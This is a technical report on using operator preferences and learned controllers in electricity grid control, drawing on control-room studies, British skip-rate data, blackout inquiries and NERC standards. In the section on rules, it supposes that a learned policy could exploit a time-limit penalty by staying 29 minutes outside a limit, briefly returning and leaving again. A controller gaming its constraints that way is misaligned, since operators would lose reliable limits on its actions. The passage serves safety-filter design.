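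The first version that TenneT put into use had a fixed shortlist of plans and recalculated only the flows for each new day. Computing new plans every day took too long, and operators would have had to study a set of unfamiliar plans each evening. Engineers update the list about once a month, after going through new plans with the operators. Operators' judgement therefore shapes the tool through discussion, without a reward model.

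A log of operators' choices could still train one. If an operator picks plan $k$ from a list, the usual extension of the Bradley–Terry model gives that choice the probability

$$P(k) = \frac{e^{R(k)}}{\sum_j e^{R(j)}},$$

where the sum runs over all the plans on the list. Picking one plan out of 25 then carries information about 24 comparisons. But the formula assumes that the operator considered all 25. An operator who sorts the table by loading and opens the top two plans has compared two, so the log would need to show which plans the operator looked at. A vetted shortlist also contains no really bad plans, and a reward model trained on it would have no examples of what to avoid.

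### A user group of eight

Viebahn, Ayedh and colleagues (2025), in *User Experience Evaluation of an AI-Based Decision-Support Tool*, tested GridOptions on its entire user group of eight senior operators. In individual sessions in the control room, each operator worked through 11 small tasks, such as finding the overloaded hours or opening a substation drawing. Four operators completed every task unaided, two had a question about the substation drawings, and two needed help more often. Nobody failed a task, and the average task success score was 90 out of 100.

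The trust score was lower, at 69. The operators had little experience of AI tools and were neutral about relying on them, but were positive about what AI might do for their work. Three of the eight then used the tool more freely, gave it 92 for usability and put their workload at the very bottom of the scale. The researchers had picked two of the three for doing especially well on the tasks, so these ratings probably make the tool look better than it is. Two of the five researchers worked at TenneT, which developed the tool.

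Task success in this study means finding the right button or table, so it does not measure whether the operator chose a good switching plan. Viebahn and colleagues note that the test included no situation in which the tool gave poor advice, and that heavy workload or stress might change the results. The study therefore shows that operators can use the software, but it provides no evidence on automation bias.

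Operators sometimes skipped the substation drawings because they already knew which switches a plan involved. This matters for preference data because a log would show an operator accepting a plan without opening its last page, which looks like careless approval.

The size of the group limits how fast anyone could collect comparisons. If all eight operators labelled pairs for half an hour a week, at two minutes per pair, they would produce 120 comparisons a week. Collecting 700, the number Christiano and colleagues used for their robotics tasks, would take about six weeks. The 5,500 they used for Atari games would take most of a year. A dataset of 15,000, large enough for a 95% chance of including a condition found in one segment in 10,000, would take almost two and a half years. These times would double if two operators labelled each pair, which engineers would need to tell a personal habit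 from a shared judgement.

The eight operators are the whole user group, so their labels show what TenneT's current users prefer without sampling error, but what their successors will prefer is uncertain. If six of the eight favour a plan, and engineers treat the eight as a random sample of everyone who might ever do the job, the 95% confidence interval for the share in favour runs from about 35% to 97%. A single retirement would remove an eighth of the labellers. Engineers could test how much such a change matters by training a reward model on seven operators, predicting the eighth's choices, and repeating this for each operator.

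TenneT could also ask its less senior operators for labels. *Advancing Power Grid Decision-Making* (Koster, 2025), a master's thesis based on observation in a TenneT control room, reports that regular operators each look after a region, coordinate maintenance and handle simple congestion, often under supervision. Senior operators take over when congestion is complex or critical. Regular operators' labels would therefore be most useful for routine cases, for which data are already easiest to get.

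### An overload that nobody forecast

Koster watched eight operators, both senior and regular, over the last four hours of one shift and the first four of the next. The operators consulted GridOptions to compare its suggestions with their own judgement. They also constantly checked other sources, including live measurements, load forecasts, electricity prices, maintenance schedules, a weather map and the telephone. Forecasts ran only every one to three hours and were often out of date. Sometimes an operator noticed congestion but decided to do nothing, because a falling electricity price would soon lead producers to cut output and relieve it. A log would show the same inaction if the operator had missed the congestion.

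During the observation, an operator saw the loading on one part of the grid rise to 110%. He began preparing a backup plan but did not yet act. The forecast showed no congestion there. When the loading reached 120% and alarms came in, he worked out two ways of rerouting the power and tested both in a simulation, but neither reduced the overload enough. Redispatch would have taken too long. He then found that isolating a section of the grid would remove the overload but leave the grid without N-1 security. He confirmed this in a simulation and had a colleague carry out the switching.

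With the temporary fix in place, he ordered redispatch from one producer and then from a second, because the first could not cover the 50 MW surplus. While waiting, he looked for the cause and found that a plant that had declared an output of 0 MW was producing 70 MW.

GridOptions plays no part in Koster's account of this episode. The tool works from forecasts, and the forecast was wrong. Operators normally use it the evening before, when they have time to compare plans, so records of that use contain little about how they decide once an overload has begun. Two half-shifts are also too short to show how often such episodes occur or whether other operators would have responded the same way.

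The episode also complicates the design in which a safety filter enforces the limits and operators' preferences determine the choice among the remaining actions. A filter that rejected every action that breached the N-1 rule would have blocked the isolation and left the overload in place until redispatch took effect. Koster reports that operators sometimes knowingly let the loading that would follow a failure reach 100–120% of the limit. They allow more leeway for overhead lines, which cool better than underground cables. For these operators, the N-1 rule has exceptions that depend on the equipment, the alternatives and how long the breach will last. A filter would need a separate emergency mode for such exceptions, and operators' judgements could help engineers define it.

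### Passing over the cheapest unit

Great Britain has a much larger public record of control-room decisions. The National Energy System Operator (NESO) balances supply and demand there through a market called the Balancing Mechanism. Power plants, batteries and other units submit offers, which are prices for producing more, and bids, which are prices for producing less. NESO's operators, called control engineers, accept the ones they need. A skip occurs when they accept a more expensive action when a cheaper one was available.

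NESO's *Incentives July 2026 Report* (2026) gives a skip rate of 39% for July. The calculation leaves out actions taken for other purposes, such as relieving a bottleneck, and its figures fit the formula

$$\text{skip rate} = \frac{\text{volume passed over}}{\text{volume that price order would have used}} = \frac{241\ \text{GWh}}{615\ \text{GWh}} \approx 39\%.$$

The skip rate fell from 43% in January 2025 to 32% in December, according to Dyke in *Positive progress on skip rates and next steps*. Dyke, who directs system operations at NESO, credits many small changes to data, software and procedures. The rate averaged 31% from January to June 2026, just above the 30% target, but the monthly rate rose from 30% in May to 35% in June and 39% in July.

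| Type of unit | Skip rate, July 2025 | Skip rate, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Batteries | 44% | 44% |
| Combined-cycle gas plants | 38% | 26% |
| Pumped storage | 77% | 49% |
| Wind | 43% | 20% |
| Biomass | 37% | 17% |
| All units | 42% | 39% |

The overall rate fell much less than most of its parts because batteries, which engineers skip often, now make up far more of the total. Batteries' share of the volume that engineers would have used if they had followed price order rose from 28% in July 2025 to 61% a year later. Excluding batteries, the rate fell from about 41% to 31%. A change in the overall rate can therefore reflect which units are competing as well as how engineers choose among them.

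Another measure gives a less favourable picture of batteries. Modo Energy, which analyses the battery market, reports that batteries offered more than twice as much volume in summer 2026 as in the previous summer, but NESO accepted almost the same amount as before. This comparison covers everything that batteries offered, whereas the skip rate counts only what NESO would have used if it had followed price order. The comparison also leaves out bids, which made up most of the battery volume in NESO's July figures.

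### Preference, missing constraint or software gap

Most of the reasons NESO gives for skips are not engineers' preferences, so a skip cannot be treated as preference data without knowing why the engineer chose the more expensive of two options.

Some skips save money over a longer period. Suppose a battery offers 50 MWh at £80 per MWh at 16:00 and a gas plant offers the same amount at £90. Using the gas plant costs £500 more. But if using the battery would leave it empty at 18:00, when the next alternative costs £200 per MWh, holding it back saves £6,000 then. The 16:00 decision still counts as a skip because the method assesses each five-minute period separately. NESO believes similar decisions explain part of the rise in June and July. Engineers sometimes committed slow plants early and kept batteries for later, then didn't need the batteries because conditions changed. A reward model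 trained on five-minute segments would learn from such cases that engineers dislike cheap batteries. With segments of several hours, it could learn that they value stored energy before an evening peak.

Other skips involve batteries on the congested side of a bottleneck. NESO's *Skip rates* explains that such a battery may sell its power on the wholesale market, receive an instruction not to deliver it, and then sell it again for the next trading period. Choosing the cheapest action in each period can therefore raise the cost of the whole episode. Some engineers choose not to use the battery for this reason, and each refusal counts as a skip. NESO is considering whether to turn this judgement into a rule, for example by using generators ahead of such batteries or limiting how often a battery may cycle during an episode. It consulted the industry on these options until 26 November 2026. Skips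 can thus help engineers find a missing constraint, but here people had to investigate the reason for the skips before anyone could write a rule.

Missing data also explain some skips. A battery's price does not show how long the battery can keep delivering power. New rules require battery owners to report how much energy they can deliver or absorb, with a deadline of 5 November 2026 for full operation.

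Finally, the software seems to cause some skips. In December 2023, NESO introduced a platform that can send hundreds of instructions with a single command. Between the last quarter of 2023 and the first quarter of 2025, the number of instructions to batteries rose by 1,347% and the volume by 425%. Part of this increase reflects the growing number of batteries, but engineers had presumably also skipped small units because instructing them one at a time took too long. Staffing may also have mattered, since NESO's *Dispatch Transparency* (2025) lists additional dispatch engineers and a full-time battery dispatch engineer among its measures. A policy trained to imitate decisions from 2023 would have learned to avoid batteries for reasons that no longer apply.

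None of these explanations involves the kind of preference a reward model is supposed to capture, in which an operator weighs cost against something nobody has quantified. Such preferences may well be in the data, since NESO lists security of supply and a unit's position on the grid among the reasons for departing from price order. But the published rate combines skips that reflect such preferences with all other skips, so engineers should not treat a skip as a label without knowing its cause.

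The skip rate was higher in June and July than in April and May. Heat, low wind and plant outages left the British grid with tight margins on several days in those two summer months, and NESO attributes the rise partly to harder balancing conditions. If engineers depart from price order more often when the grid is under strain, a policy trained on data from a quiet spring would have few examples of the most important decisions.

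### Cooling plants under direct control

In the Dutch and British control rooms, people still make the decisions. Learned control has gone further in cooling buildings. In 2016, Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind introduced software that recommended settings for the cooling equipment in Google's data centres, and operators applied the settings by hand. Operators said that carrying out the recommendations took too much effort and supervision, and DeepMind's 2018 article *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* describes the subsequent move to direct control by the software.

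Every five minutes, neural networks in the new version predict how different combinations of settings would affect energy use. The software discards actions whose predicted effects are too uncertain and checks the rest against safety limits that the operators defined. The plant's own control system then checks the chosen action against a second set of limits before carrying it out. Operators can end the software's control at any time, and conventional rules then take over. Google also kept the software within a narrower range than the equipment allowed, giving up some savings for reliability. Energy savings relative to past performance grew from about 12% to about 30% over the first months.

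*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo et al., 2022) reports later trials at two commercial sites, run with the equipment maker Trane Technologies. The controller saved about 9% of energy at one site and 13% at the other. These figures and the 30% come from different buildings and baselines, so the lower savings do not show that the method got worse.

In Google's data centres, operators set limits, and the goal was to reduce energy use, which a meter can measure. The deployments therefore support enforcing operators' limits separately from the learned policy, but they do not test learning from comparisons. Mistakes in cooling are also easier to recover from than mistakes on a transmission grid, because a building warms up gradually and the conventional controller is a reliable fallback. During a cascading failure, a grid operator may have only minutes and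 no fallback known to be safe.

### What other system operators use, and what they can reconstruct

GridOptions is one of several topology tools now in use. NESO's *Network Topology Optimisation*, a survey based on interviews with nine system operators and six software suppliers, reports that 13 system operators have partly developed tools in operation. One supplier's tool in North America has saved $100 million in congestion costs. The survey found no tool that a system operator had fully integrated with its other control-room software, and none that handles line limits, voltage and stability automatically and at scale. Most system operators use their tools for planning. Only a handful are trying reinforcement learning or other machine learning, and this work is at an early stage.

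In most cases, a support team runs the software and advises the control room. The tool's log therefore records the support staff's actions, and the operator's decision may exist only as a phone call or a switching order. Anyone collecting preference data would first have to find out whose choices the log contains. The survey also describes the tools' interfaces as underdeveloped for operators and calls for "auditability", the ability to check afterwards how a decision was made.

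British experience shows how hard this is even with detailed data. National Grid ESO, NESO's predecessor, published a dataset that assigns reasons to actions taken out of price order, and said that it lacked a reason for less than 1% of actions in any month. Yet the *BM Skip Rates Phase 2 Report* (2024) by LCP Delta, a consultancy that National Grid ESO had hired, describes many of the out-of-order actions in that dataset as unexplained. Both statements can be true because there are so many actions. NESO's control room took more than 200,000 balancing actions in June 2026, or nearly five a minute, and 1% of that would be about 2,000.

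NESO set up a separate investigation to find out why its own engineers skip units. NESO's *Skip Rate RCA Outcomes* describes a first phase of gathering possible causes in workshops and exploring the data, and a second phase to measure and test those causes. Much of this work would have been unnecessary if the logs had recorded the engineers' reasons. The cost of skips has been easier to check. LCP Delta independently recalculated NESO's figures for *Materiality of skip rates* (2025) and got exactly the same results, but did not check the underlying data on which units NESO would have used if it had followed price order.

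To support preference learning, a record would need to include the chosen action, the version of the forecast on the operator's screen, the plans the operator opened, the results of any simulations, and a short reason for the choice, along with anything that logging rules require. An operator taking five actions a minute can't write a reason for each one, but a senior operator who chooses one switching plan in an evening could. In the overload that Koster observed, the switching log alone would show an operator making the grid less secure, and a reader would need the redispatch tickets and the plant's false declaration to understand why he did it.

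## Incident reports: failures of automated dispatch

After a major blackout, investigators combine measurements, software logs, telephone transcripts and interviews into a fuller record than ordinary control-room logs provide. They can often establish what operators knew when they made each decision. Official reports on blackouts in 2003, 2011 and 2025 show that operators mainly lacked information, such as which lines were in service or when a neighbour's equipment would disconnect, and preference labels could have supplied little of it.

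### Ohio, August 2003

The blackout of 14 August 2003 affected an estimated 50 million people in the United States and Canada, according to the American energy regulator FERC and the reliability body NERC (2012). It began on the grid of FirstEnergy, an Ohio utility. MISO, a regional coordinator, was responsible for monitoring that grid.

MISO relied on a state estimator, a program that turns incomplete and slightly inconsistent measurements into one picture of the grid. The usual method looks for the state $x$ that minimises

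$$\sum_i \frac{\left(z_i - h_i(x)\right)^2}{\sigma_i^2},$$

where $z_i$ is a measurement, $h_i(x)$ is the value that a model of the grid predicts for it, and $\sigma_i$ is the typical error of that meter. The model needs to know which lines are in service. Suppose two identical parallel lines normally share 120 MW and one of them is out. The meters read 120 and 0, but a model that still includes both lines predicts 60 on each. No state fits the measurements, so the program fails or reports a large mismatch.

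The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *August 14th Blackout* describes how MISO's state estimator was disabled for most of the afternoon because line outages were missing from its data.

| Time | Grid and software | Staff |
|---|---|---|
| 12:15 | MISO's estimator reports a large mismatch | An analyst corrects the line's status by 13:00, forgets to switch the automatic five-minute runs back on, and goes to lunch |
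| 13:31 | A 597 MW generating unit trips in northern Ohio | FirstEnergy does not check whether its grid could withstand another loss |
| 14:14 | FirstEnergy's alarm software stalls | Nobody notices, because no alarm reports the failure |
| 14:40 | MISO's estimator runs automatically again but fails, because its model lacks a second outage | Staff take until 15:29 to establish that the second line is out |
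| 14:41–14:54 | FirstEnergy's main server fails, and the backup takes over the stalled software and fails too | Automatic pages reach the computer staff, who do not tell the operators |
| 15:05 | A 345 kV line touches a tree and trips, and the grid no longer meets the N-1 rule | FirstEnergy's operators do not know that the line is out |
| 15:08 | The main server restarts with its alarms still frozen | The computer staff believe they have fixed the problem |
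| 15:46 | Only disconnecting at least 1,500 MW of customers might still prevent a blackout | Nobody disconnects any |
| 16:06 | Another 345 kV line trips and starts an uncontrollable cascade | |

FirstEnergy's system kept collecting valid measurements and sending them to MISO and neighbouring utilities. When one of those utilities phoned at 14:32 about a line that had tripped and reconnected, FirstEnergy had no alarm or log of the event. Its operators discounted such reports because the reports conflicted with their outdated information. MISO received alarms about FirstEnergy's circuit breakers, but its operators had to look up which line each breaker belonged to, and they missed the alarms.

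With both servers down, screens that normally refreshed every one to three seconds took up to 59 seconds to do so. The pens on the control room's paper charts drew flat lines at the last valid reading. Automatic generation control also stopped twice, for nearly 15 minutes each time, with no apparent effect on the blackout.

In *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004), NERC attributed the blackout to the decisions, actions and omissions of the people and organisations involved, and declined to count the failure of the alarm software as a cause. For example, the computer staff did not phone the control room. With a call, the operators would have known to check their measurements by hand.

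If FirstEnergy's operators had labelled segments that afternoon using only their own screens, they would probably have preferred leaving the grid alone. A controller that bypassed the alarm software and read the measurements directly might have detected the lost line. But that advantage would have come from its inputs, and a conventional program could have had it too.

Preferences do matter for the decision at 15:46. Suppose that disconnecting 1,500 MW of customers would certainly prevent a blackout of 30,000 MW. An operator who cares only about the expected number of megawatts lost should disconnect them once the probability $p$ of the blackout satisfies

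$$30{,}000\,p > 1{,}500,$$

or once it exceeds 5%. An operator who considers deliberate disconnection twice as bad as an accidental loss would wait until 10%. Comparisons could reveal which of these weightings operators hold, but not whether the risk at 15:46 was 1% or 90%.

### Arizona and California, September 2011

On 8 September 2011, an 11-minute cascade cut off about 2.7 million customers in Arizona, southern California and the Mexican state of Baja California. FERC and NERC report that 44 minutes earlier, contingency analysis software at the Imperial Irrigation District, a California utility, had shown that losing one of two transformers at its Coachella Valley substation would overload the other enough to disconnect it. The operator did not have the results on display, and the program's alarms made no sound.

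At 15:27:39 a 500 kV line that brought power west from Arizona tripped. A technician isolating equipment at a substation had written the completion time for step 6 of his instructions beside step 8. He therefore skipped two steps and opened a switch that was still carrying current. Relays correctly cleared the resulting fault in 43 milliseconds.

When the line tripped, its power moved to parallel routes, and the loading on the Coachella Valley transformers jumped to 130% of their normal rating. Within three seconds their meters had gone off the scale, so neither the utility nor the regional coordinator could see the true loading. The relays were set at 127%, not far above the emergency rating of 110%, and disconnected both transformers within 40 seconds.

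A North American standard's guideline is to set such relays so that a transformer can carry at least 150% of its nameplate rating or 115% of its highest emergency rating, whichever is greater. If the nameplate and normal ratings were the same here, the second figure would be 126.5%, so the 150% setting would apply. At that setting, a loading of 130% would not have tripped the relays, and operators would have had more time to respond.

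Operators at Arizona Public Service, which ran the tripped line, told the coordinator that the line would be back in service within minutes. They could not see that the difference in voltage angle between its two ends had grown too large for reconnection. The relays allowed reconnection only up to a difference of 60 degrees. The inquiry's simulation put the difference above that, with too little generation available to reduce it.

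Other automatic schemes then made the problem worse. One disconnected more than 400 MW of generation in Mexico, which put more load on the last main route into San Diego. When the current on that route stayed above 8,000 amps, a scheme at the San Onofre nuclear plant separated San Diego from the grid to its north. San Diego, Baja California and parts of the surrounding region blacked out within 30 seconds, and both nuclear units shut down. The owner of the separation scheme classed it as a "safety net", a protection against rare and severe disturbances. None of the affected companies, including the owner, had studied its effect on the wider grid.

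An operator comparing plans for that afternoon could have chosen to run more local generation to reduce the load on the transformers, but this would have cost money and shown no benefit in most simulated afternoons. The operator also had reason to favour the cheaper plan because the same 500 kV line had tripped as recently as 7 July without causing a cascade. The missing facts were a relay setting and the effect of losing a line on a neighbour's grid. A contingency check that modelled both could have turned them into a hard constraint without any preference labels.

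The inquiry's reconstruction could nevertheless be useful for preference learning. Synchronised sensors had recorded the grid 30 times a second, and the investigators built a simulation that closely matched the measured flows. They used it to test the effects of generation at other locations, different relay settings and redesigned protection schemes. Operators could compare segments from these simulations. Each pair would show two responses to the same real emergency, which random sampling almost never produces.

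### Spain and Portugal, April 2025

The blackout of 28 April 2025 was the first in Europe caused by excessive voltage. The main evidence comes from a 49-member expert panel under ENTSO-E, the association of European system operators. The panel's chairs came from Austrian and Hungarian operators that the blackout did not affect.

Voltage rises when the equipment on a grid absorbs too little reactive power. Lightly loaded lines push voltage up. Generators and shunt reactors can absorb reactive power. Shunt reactors are large coils that Spanish operators switch in and out by hand.

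The disconnections in the table come from ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), a briefing on the findings, and the control-room actions come from Red Eléctrica's *Blackout in the Spanish Peninsular Electrical System the 28th of April 2025* (2025). Red Eléctrica is the Spanish system operator and has an interest in how people judge those actions.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:03 | Power and voltage begin to oscillate. Operators connect more lines, reduce exports to France, and disconnect shunt reactors because voltage is dipping |
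| 12:16–12:19 | Oscillations return. Operators disconnect more reactors and reduce exports to France and Portugal |
| 12:22 | The oscillations subside and voltage rises. Operators begin reconnecting reactors and choose an additional gas plant in the south, which needs 90 minutes to start |
| 12:32:00 | Voltage starts to climb as large renewable plants cut output by about 500 MW |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada trips, disconnecting 355 MW |
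| 12:33:16 | Solar plants near Badajoz disconnect, removing 727 MW |
| 12:33:17 | Another 928 MW of wind and solar generation starts to disconnect across five provinces |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal start to lose synchronism with the rest of Europe, and automatic load shedding begins |
| 12:33:24 | The grid collapses |

The operators' measures damped the oscillations but also raised the voltage. Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*, a summary of the final report, describes this as a side effect of reducing exports and connecting lines.

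The way dispatch reduced those exports added to the problem. According to Red Eléctrica, the balancing process treated the whole country as a single point and accepted the cheapest offers to reduce output. Most of these came from solar plants in the south, so the reductions lowered the flow on many of the long lines towards France. Under Spanish rules, these plants also absorbed reactive power in fixed proportion to their output,

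$$Q = P \tan\varphi ,$$

where $P$ is the plant's output, $Q$ the reactive power it absorbs and $\varphi$ a fixed angle. At an illustrative power factor ($\cos\varphi$) of 0.98, reducing output by 500 MW removes about 100 megavars of absorption, regardless of whether voltage is already too high.

A dispatch order based on price had therefore left out an important factor, and preference learning aims to correct such omissions. Operators might have preferred to pay more for reductions elsewhere. But once engineers know the formula, they can add it to the dispatch model instead of inferring it from comparisons.

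The disconnections then fed on themselves, because each one removed absorption and raised the voltage further. In a simplified model, suppose that every rise of 1 kV causes disconnections that add another $g$ kV. An initial rise $\Delta V_0$ then grows to

$$\Delta V_0\,(1 + g + g^2 + \dots) = \frac{\Delta V_0}{1-g} \qquad (0 \le g < 1).$$

An initial rise of 2 kV becomes 4 kV if $g$ is 0.5 and 20 kV if $g$ is 0.9. If $g$ is 1 or more, the voltage keeps rising until no equipment is left to disconnect. Two afternoons can have the same voltage and very different values of $g$, so an operator comparing them on a screen could not tell which was close to collapse.

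A safety filter could have missed the danger too. If it compared predicted transmission voltages with Spain's limit of 435 kV, it would probably have allowed every action the operators took before 12:32. When the Granada transformer tripped, the voltage on its transmission side was only 417.9 kV, but the protection that disconnected it was measuring the lower-voltage side. The panel also found plants with protection set to trip at lower voltages than the rules permitted.

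Other automated systems worked as designed but did not help. Load shedding disconnects customers to protect a grid whose frequency is falling, but this also raises voltage. A direct-current link kept exporting 1,000 MW to France during the collapse because operators had switched it to constant-power mode to damp the oscillations.

Operators also had no real-time display of the gap between how much reactive power generators were supposed to absorb and how much they did, according to pv magazine's coverage of the final report. At 12:32 only about 58% of the shunt reactors' capacity was in use, and operators had no time to connect the rest by hand. The panel recommends automatic control of the reactors. Such a controller would need to respond to measured voltage within seconds, so preference labels would determine little of its behavior.

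Labels on short segments would have favored the measures that raised the voltage, because a ten-minute segment starting at 12:19 ends with the oscillations gone and the voltage within limits. A longer segment would include the collapse, but only if the simulator could reproduce it. Grid2Op calculates one steady state for each five-minute step, so it could not show the oscillations or the events of the final 84 seconds, which fit inside a single step.

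Asking operators how much spare voltage control was worth paying for would have been a more promising use of labels. The panel's simulations show that larger reactive power margins could have prevented the cascade. But the operators' views on this changed during the day. *Blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025* (Gouverneur, 2025) reports that a generating unit in Andalusia, due to run all day, became unavailable the evening before. Red Eléctrica replaced it overnight, but that morning's security assessments led it to conclude that no replacement was needed for the rest of the day. After the oscillations, the control room wanted another conventional plant in the same region. The plant needed 90 minutes to start, so operators would have had to order it by 11:03 for it to be ready by 12:33. Labels from that morning would probably have taught a policy that the plant was an unnecessary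 expense.

WattClarity's *Final Report released 'Grid Incident in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025'* (2026) quotes the panel as saying that the cause of some disconnections is unknown because some plant owners had no fault recordings. Anyone simulating the collapse for labelling would therefore have to guess at some of the disconnections. Red Eléctrica blames plants that disconnected too early or absorbed too little reactive power, and it told Enlit that it "did not fail" (*Final ENTSO-E report sheds light on 'multiple factors' that caused Iberia blackout*, 2026). The panel names a combination of causes and assigns no liability.

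### Wrong inputs to dispatch software in Australia

The Australian electricity market has a formal procedure for errors in its dispatch software. The dispatch engine runs every five minutes and selects the cheapest generators and other sources that can meet demand within the grid's limits, according to *Determination and reasons* (2023) from the AER, the national energy regulator. A wrong measurement can make the engine apply the wrong limits. *Incorrect SCADA values at Dederang Terminal Station* (2021), from AEMO, which runs the market and the grid, covers false substation readings that affected dispatch during planned work.

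AEMO's *Automated procedures for identifying dispatch intervals subject to review* sets out an earlier version of the procedure, which handles "manifestly incorrect inputs" in four steps.

1. Software looks for suspicious changes in a region's prices and in the flows to or from its neighbours.
2. It marks the interval as subject to review, and a notice tells the market.
3. It also marks the intervals that follow until staff have settled the first one.
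4. Staff reject the prices only if they conclude that an input was manifestly wrong.

Rejecting a price corrects the payments, but by then the generators have already followed their instructions. The original rule proposal, filed with the AEMC (the commission that makes the market's rules), gave staff 30 minutes to establish that an input was wrong, and the dispatch engine runs six times in that period.

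A test for sudden changes will also flag some real events, such as the loss of a large generator, and may miss an error that grows slowly. A monitor that flagged unusual actions by a learned policy would have the same trade-off. If it flagged every large change, it would flag the policy's actions most often during real emergencies.

The proposal also did not let staff declare participants' bids and offers wrong. Unlike a meter reading, which can be false, a bid is a company's choice, and no measurement can show that it should have been different. The same is true of preference labels. A similar check could detect errors in the flows shown to an operator, but not that the operator had judged correct flows badly.

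Western Australia has a separate market, where AEMO checks data before dispatch. Under AEMO's draft *WEM Procedure Identification of Affected Dispatch Intervals* (2023), software replaces unsuitable data with an alternative source where one exists. If required data has no substitute, AEMO does not run the dispatch algorithm for that interval. A learned controller could follow the same rule if operators or simpler software were ready to take over. These checks can miss errors, and AEMO's *Annual Affected Dispatch Interval Report* (2024) provides for a review of intervals that staff did not initially identify as affected.

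A dispatch engine can also produce a wrong result from correct inputs. AEMO's *Scheduling Error Report* (2022) describes an error in the engine's calculation of a constraint on 10 August 2022. The regulator issued its determination in May 2023. Engineers training a policy on the dispatch records before then would have had to find and remove the faulty runs themselves, or the policy would have learned from them as if they were correct.

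### Five kinds of failure

These cases involve five kinds of failure, which call for different remedies and leave different amounts for preference labels to contribute.

| Kind of failure | Examples | Main remedy | What labels could add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad data | Line outages missing from MISO's estimator; false readings at Dederang | Check inputs before using them | Almost nothing |
| Wrong model | Spanish balancing that ignored voltage; the Australian constraint error | Correct the model and test it against recorded events | A hint that something is missing, if operators keep rejecting one type of plan |
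| Lost visibility | FirstEnergy's silent alarms; transformer meters that went off their scale | Monitor the monitoring equipment and share data with neighbours | Almost nothing at the time |
| Automatic actions that interact | The separation scheme in 2011; load shedding during overvoltage in 2025 | Study protection settings together | A ranking of bad outcomes, if a simulator can produce them |
| Unclear handover | Computer staff who did not tell operators about failed servers; a contingency warning that nobody was watching | Decide in advance who must act and how they will know | How early operators want a warning, and how many false ones they will tolerate |

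Operators' choices, like British engineers' skips, can be a sign that a model is missing something. If Spanish operators had repeatedly replaced reductions at southern solar plants with more expensive ones elsewhere, engineers would have had a reason to ask why.

Labels are more useful for handover, because the best time for a warning depends on what operators can do with it, and they are well placed to judge that. RTE's contest treated 35 minutes' notice as ideal, but the Andalusian gas plant needed 90 minutes to start, while a shunt reactor takes far less time to connect. Operators could compare warning systems that give different amounts of notice and raise different numbers of false alarms, which would help engineers decide when the software should alert them.

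### Failures of learned controllers

All the automation in these cases (the estimator, the relays, the separation scheme and the dispatch engine) followed rules that engineers had written. These investigations include no failure of a learned controller on a live grid, and the failures of learned grid policies described earlier all occurred in simulators.

The lack of recorded failures is weak evidence of safety, because so few system operators are trying machine learning. Major inquiries also tend to follow large outages, so a policy that gradually used up the grid's safety margins might not prompt an inquiry until the margins were gone.

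Showing that a controller is safe would take a long period without failures. If severe failures occur independently at an average rate of $\lambda$ per year, the chance of seeing none in $T$ years is $e^{-\lambda T}$. Suppose the highest acceptable rate is one failure in 20 years. A controller that failed at that rate would still have a 61% chance of having no severe failures in its first ten years. The chance falls to 5% only after about 60 years. Sixty control rooms could provide 60 years of operating data in one year, but only if their grids and policies were similar enough to pool the data.

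Failures of learned controllers would also be harder to investigate. The 2011 inquiry could identify a relay setting of 127% and recommend a higher one, but a neural network has no single setting like this to correct. Retraining it to handle one event can change its behaviour in others, so engineers would have to test the whole policy again. Investigators would need the exact version of the policy, the inputs it received, and the scores it gave to the actions it rejected. The Iberian panel could not obtain even basic fault recordings from some plants.

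A learned controller would also be exposed to the older kinds of failure. A policy that took its inputs from the data behind FirstEnergy's frozen charts would have received readings of a perfectly steady grid. Real measurements fluctuate constantly, so a simple check could detect readings that had stopped changing and withdraw the policy from control. Somebody must then take over. In 2003 operators would have had more than an hour between the server failures and the cascade, but in Spain only 27 seconds passed between the Granada trip and the collapse. For events that fast, engineers and operators have to agree on the fallback beforehand and build it into automatic protection.

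## Rules: what regulation and standards allow

North America's reliability standards and the European Union's AI Act do not ban learned controllers from live grids, but they put conditions on the organisation that uses one and make it responsible for the result. Neither deals specifically with policies trained on operators' preferences, so applying the rules to such a policy takes some interpretation.

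### A certified operator at the desk

NERC's standards become mandatory in the United States once FERC approves them. NERC's staffing standard PER-003, *Operating Personnel Credentials*, requires a Transmission Operator (the organisation) to fill every real-time position that carries out reliability tasks with certified System Operators (the staff). Uncertified staff may do these tasks only under the direct supervision of a certified operator at the same position, who keeps "ultimate responsibility" for those tasks.

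The provision on uncertified staff covers people, not software. By analogy, a learned policy would be a trainee whose supervisor answers for its actions, except that the policy acts every few seconds, so the supervisor cannot ask about each action beforehand. The standard requires a certified operator to occupy the position but not to approve each action, and automatic generation control has long worked this way. Running a policy with no certified operator in the position would be a violation, and the standard classes every failure to staff a position as severe.

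NERC's *Transmission Operations* (TOP-001) requires the system operator to keep its area reliable through its own actions or by issuing "Operating Instructions" to others. Power plants and distribution companies must obey these instructions unless doing so is physically impossible or would violate safety, equipment or legal requirements. NERC's glossary defines an Operating Instruction as a command by operating personnel, so if a policy sent a redispatch order straight to another company's plant, this standard might not oblige the company to obey, although a contract or market rule could. A policy that switches only the system operator's own equipment avoids this problem. Under the standard, the settings of automatically switched equipment can serve as evidence that a system operator acted on an exceeded limit.

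Several of its requirements could go straight into a safety filter. If two limits on the same equipment differ, the stricter one applies. When a limit protects the wider interconnected grid, the system operator may not stay outside it continuously for longer than a set time, which NERC caps at 30 minutes. If engineers turned that rule into a penalty, a policy could learn to spend 29 minutes outside the limit, return for one minute and leave again. This would not satisfy the whole standard, because each excursion would still oblige the system operator to start its plan for removing the excess. A filter should therefore track both the total time outside a limit and the length of each excursion.

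The system operator must also assess the grid, including the effect of possible failures, at least every 30 minutes. A policy that acts every five minutes could take six actions between assessments. The standard doesn't require more frequent assessments for a faster controller, so engineers would have to build the N-1 check into the filter.

A topology policy might also count as a "remedial action scheme", NERC's term for automation that detects predetermined conditions and corrects them, for instance by reconfiguring the grid. Another standard, PRC-012, requires the regional coordinator to review each new or functionally changed scheme before it enters service. The coordinator has four full calendar months unless the parties agree on a different schedule. A policy that responds to any state of the grid may not count as responding to "predetermined" conditions, so it might escape review even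 though its behaviour is harder to predict than that of the schemes that require it. The damage done by the little-studied separation scheme in 2011 is a good reason to review such policies anyway.

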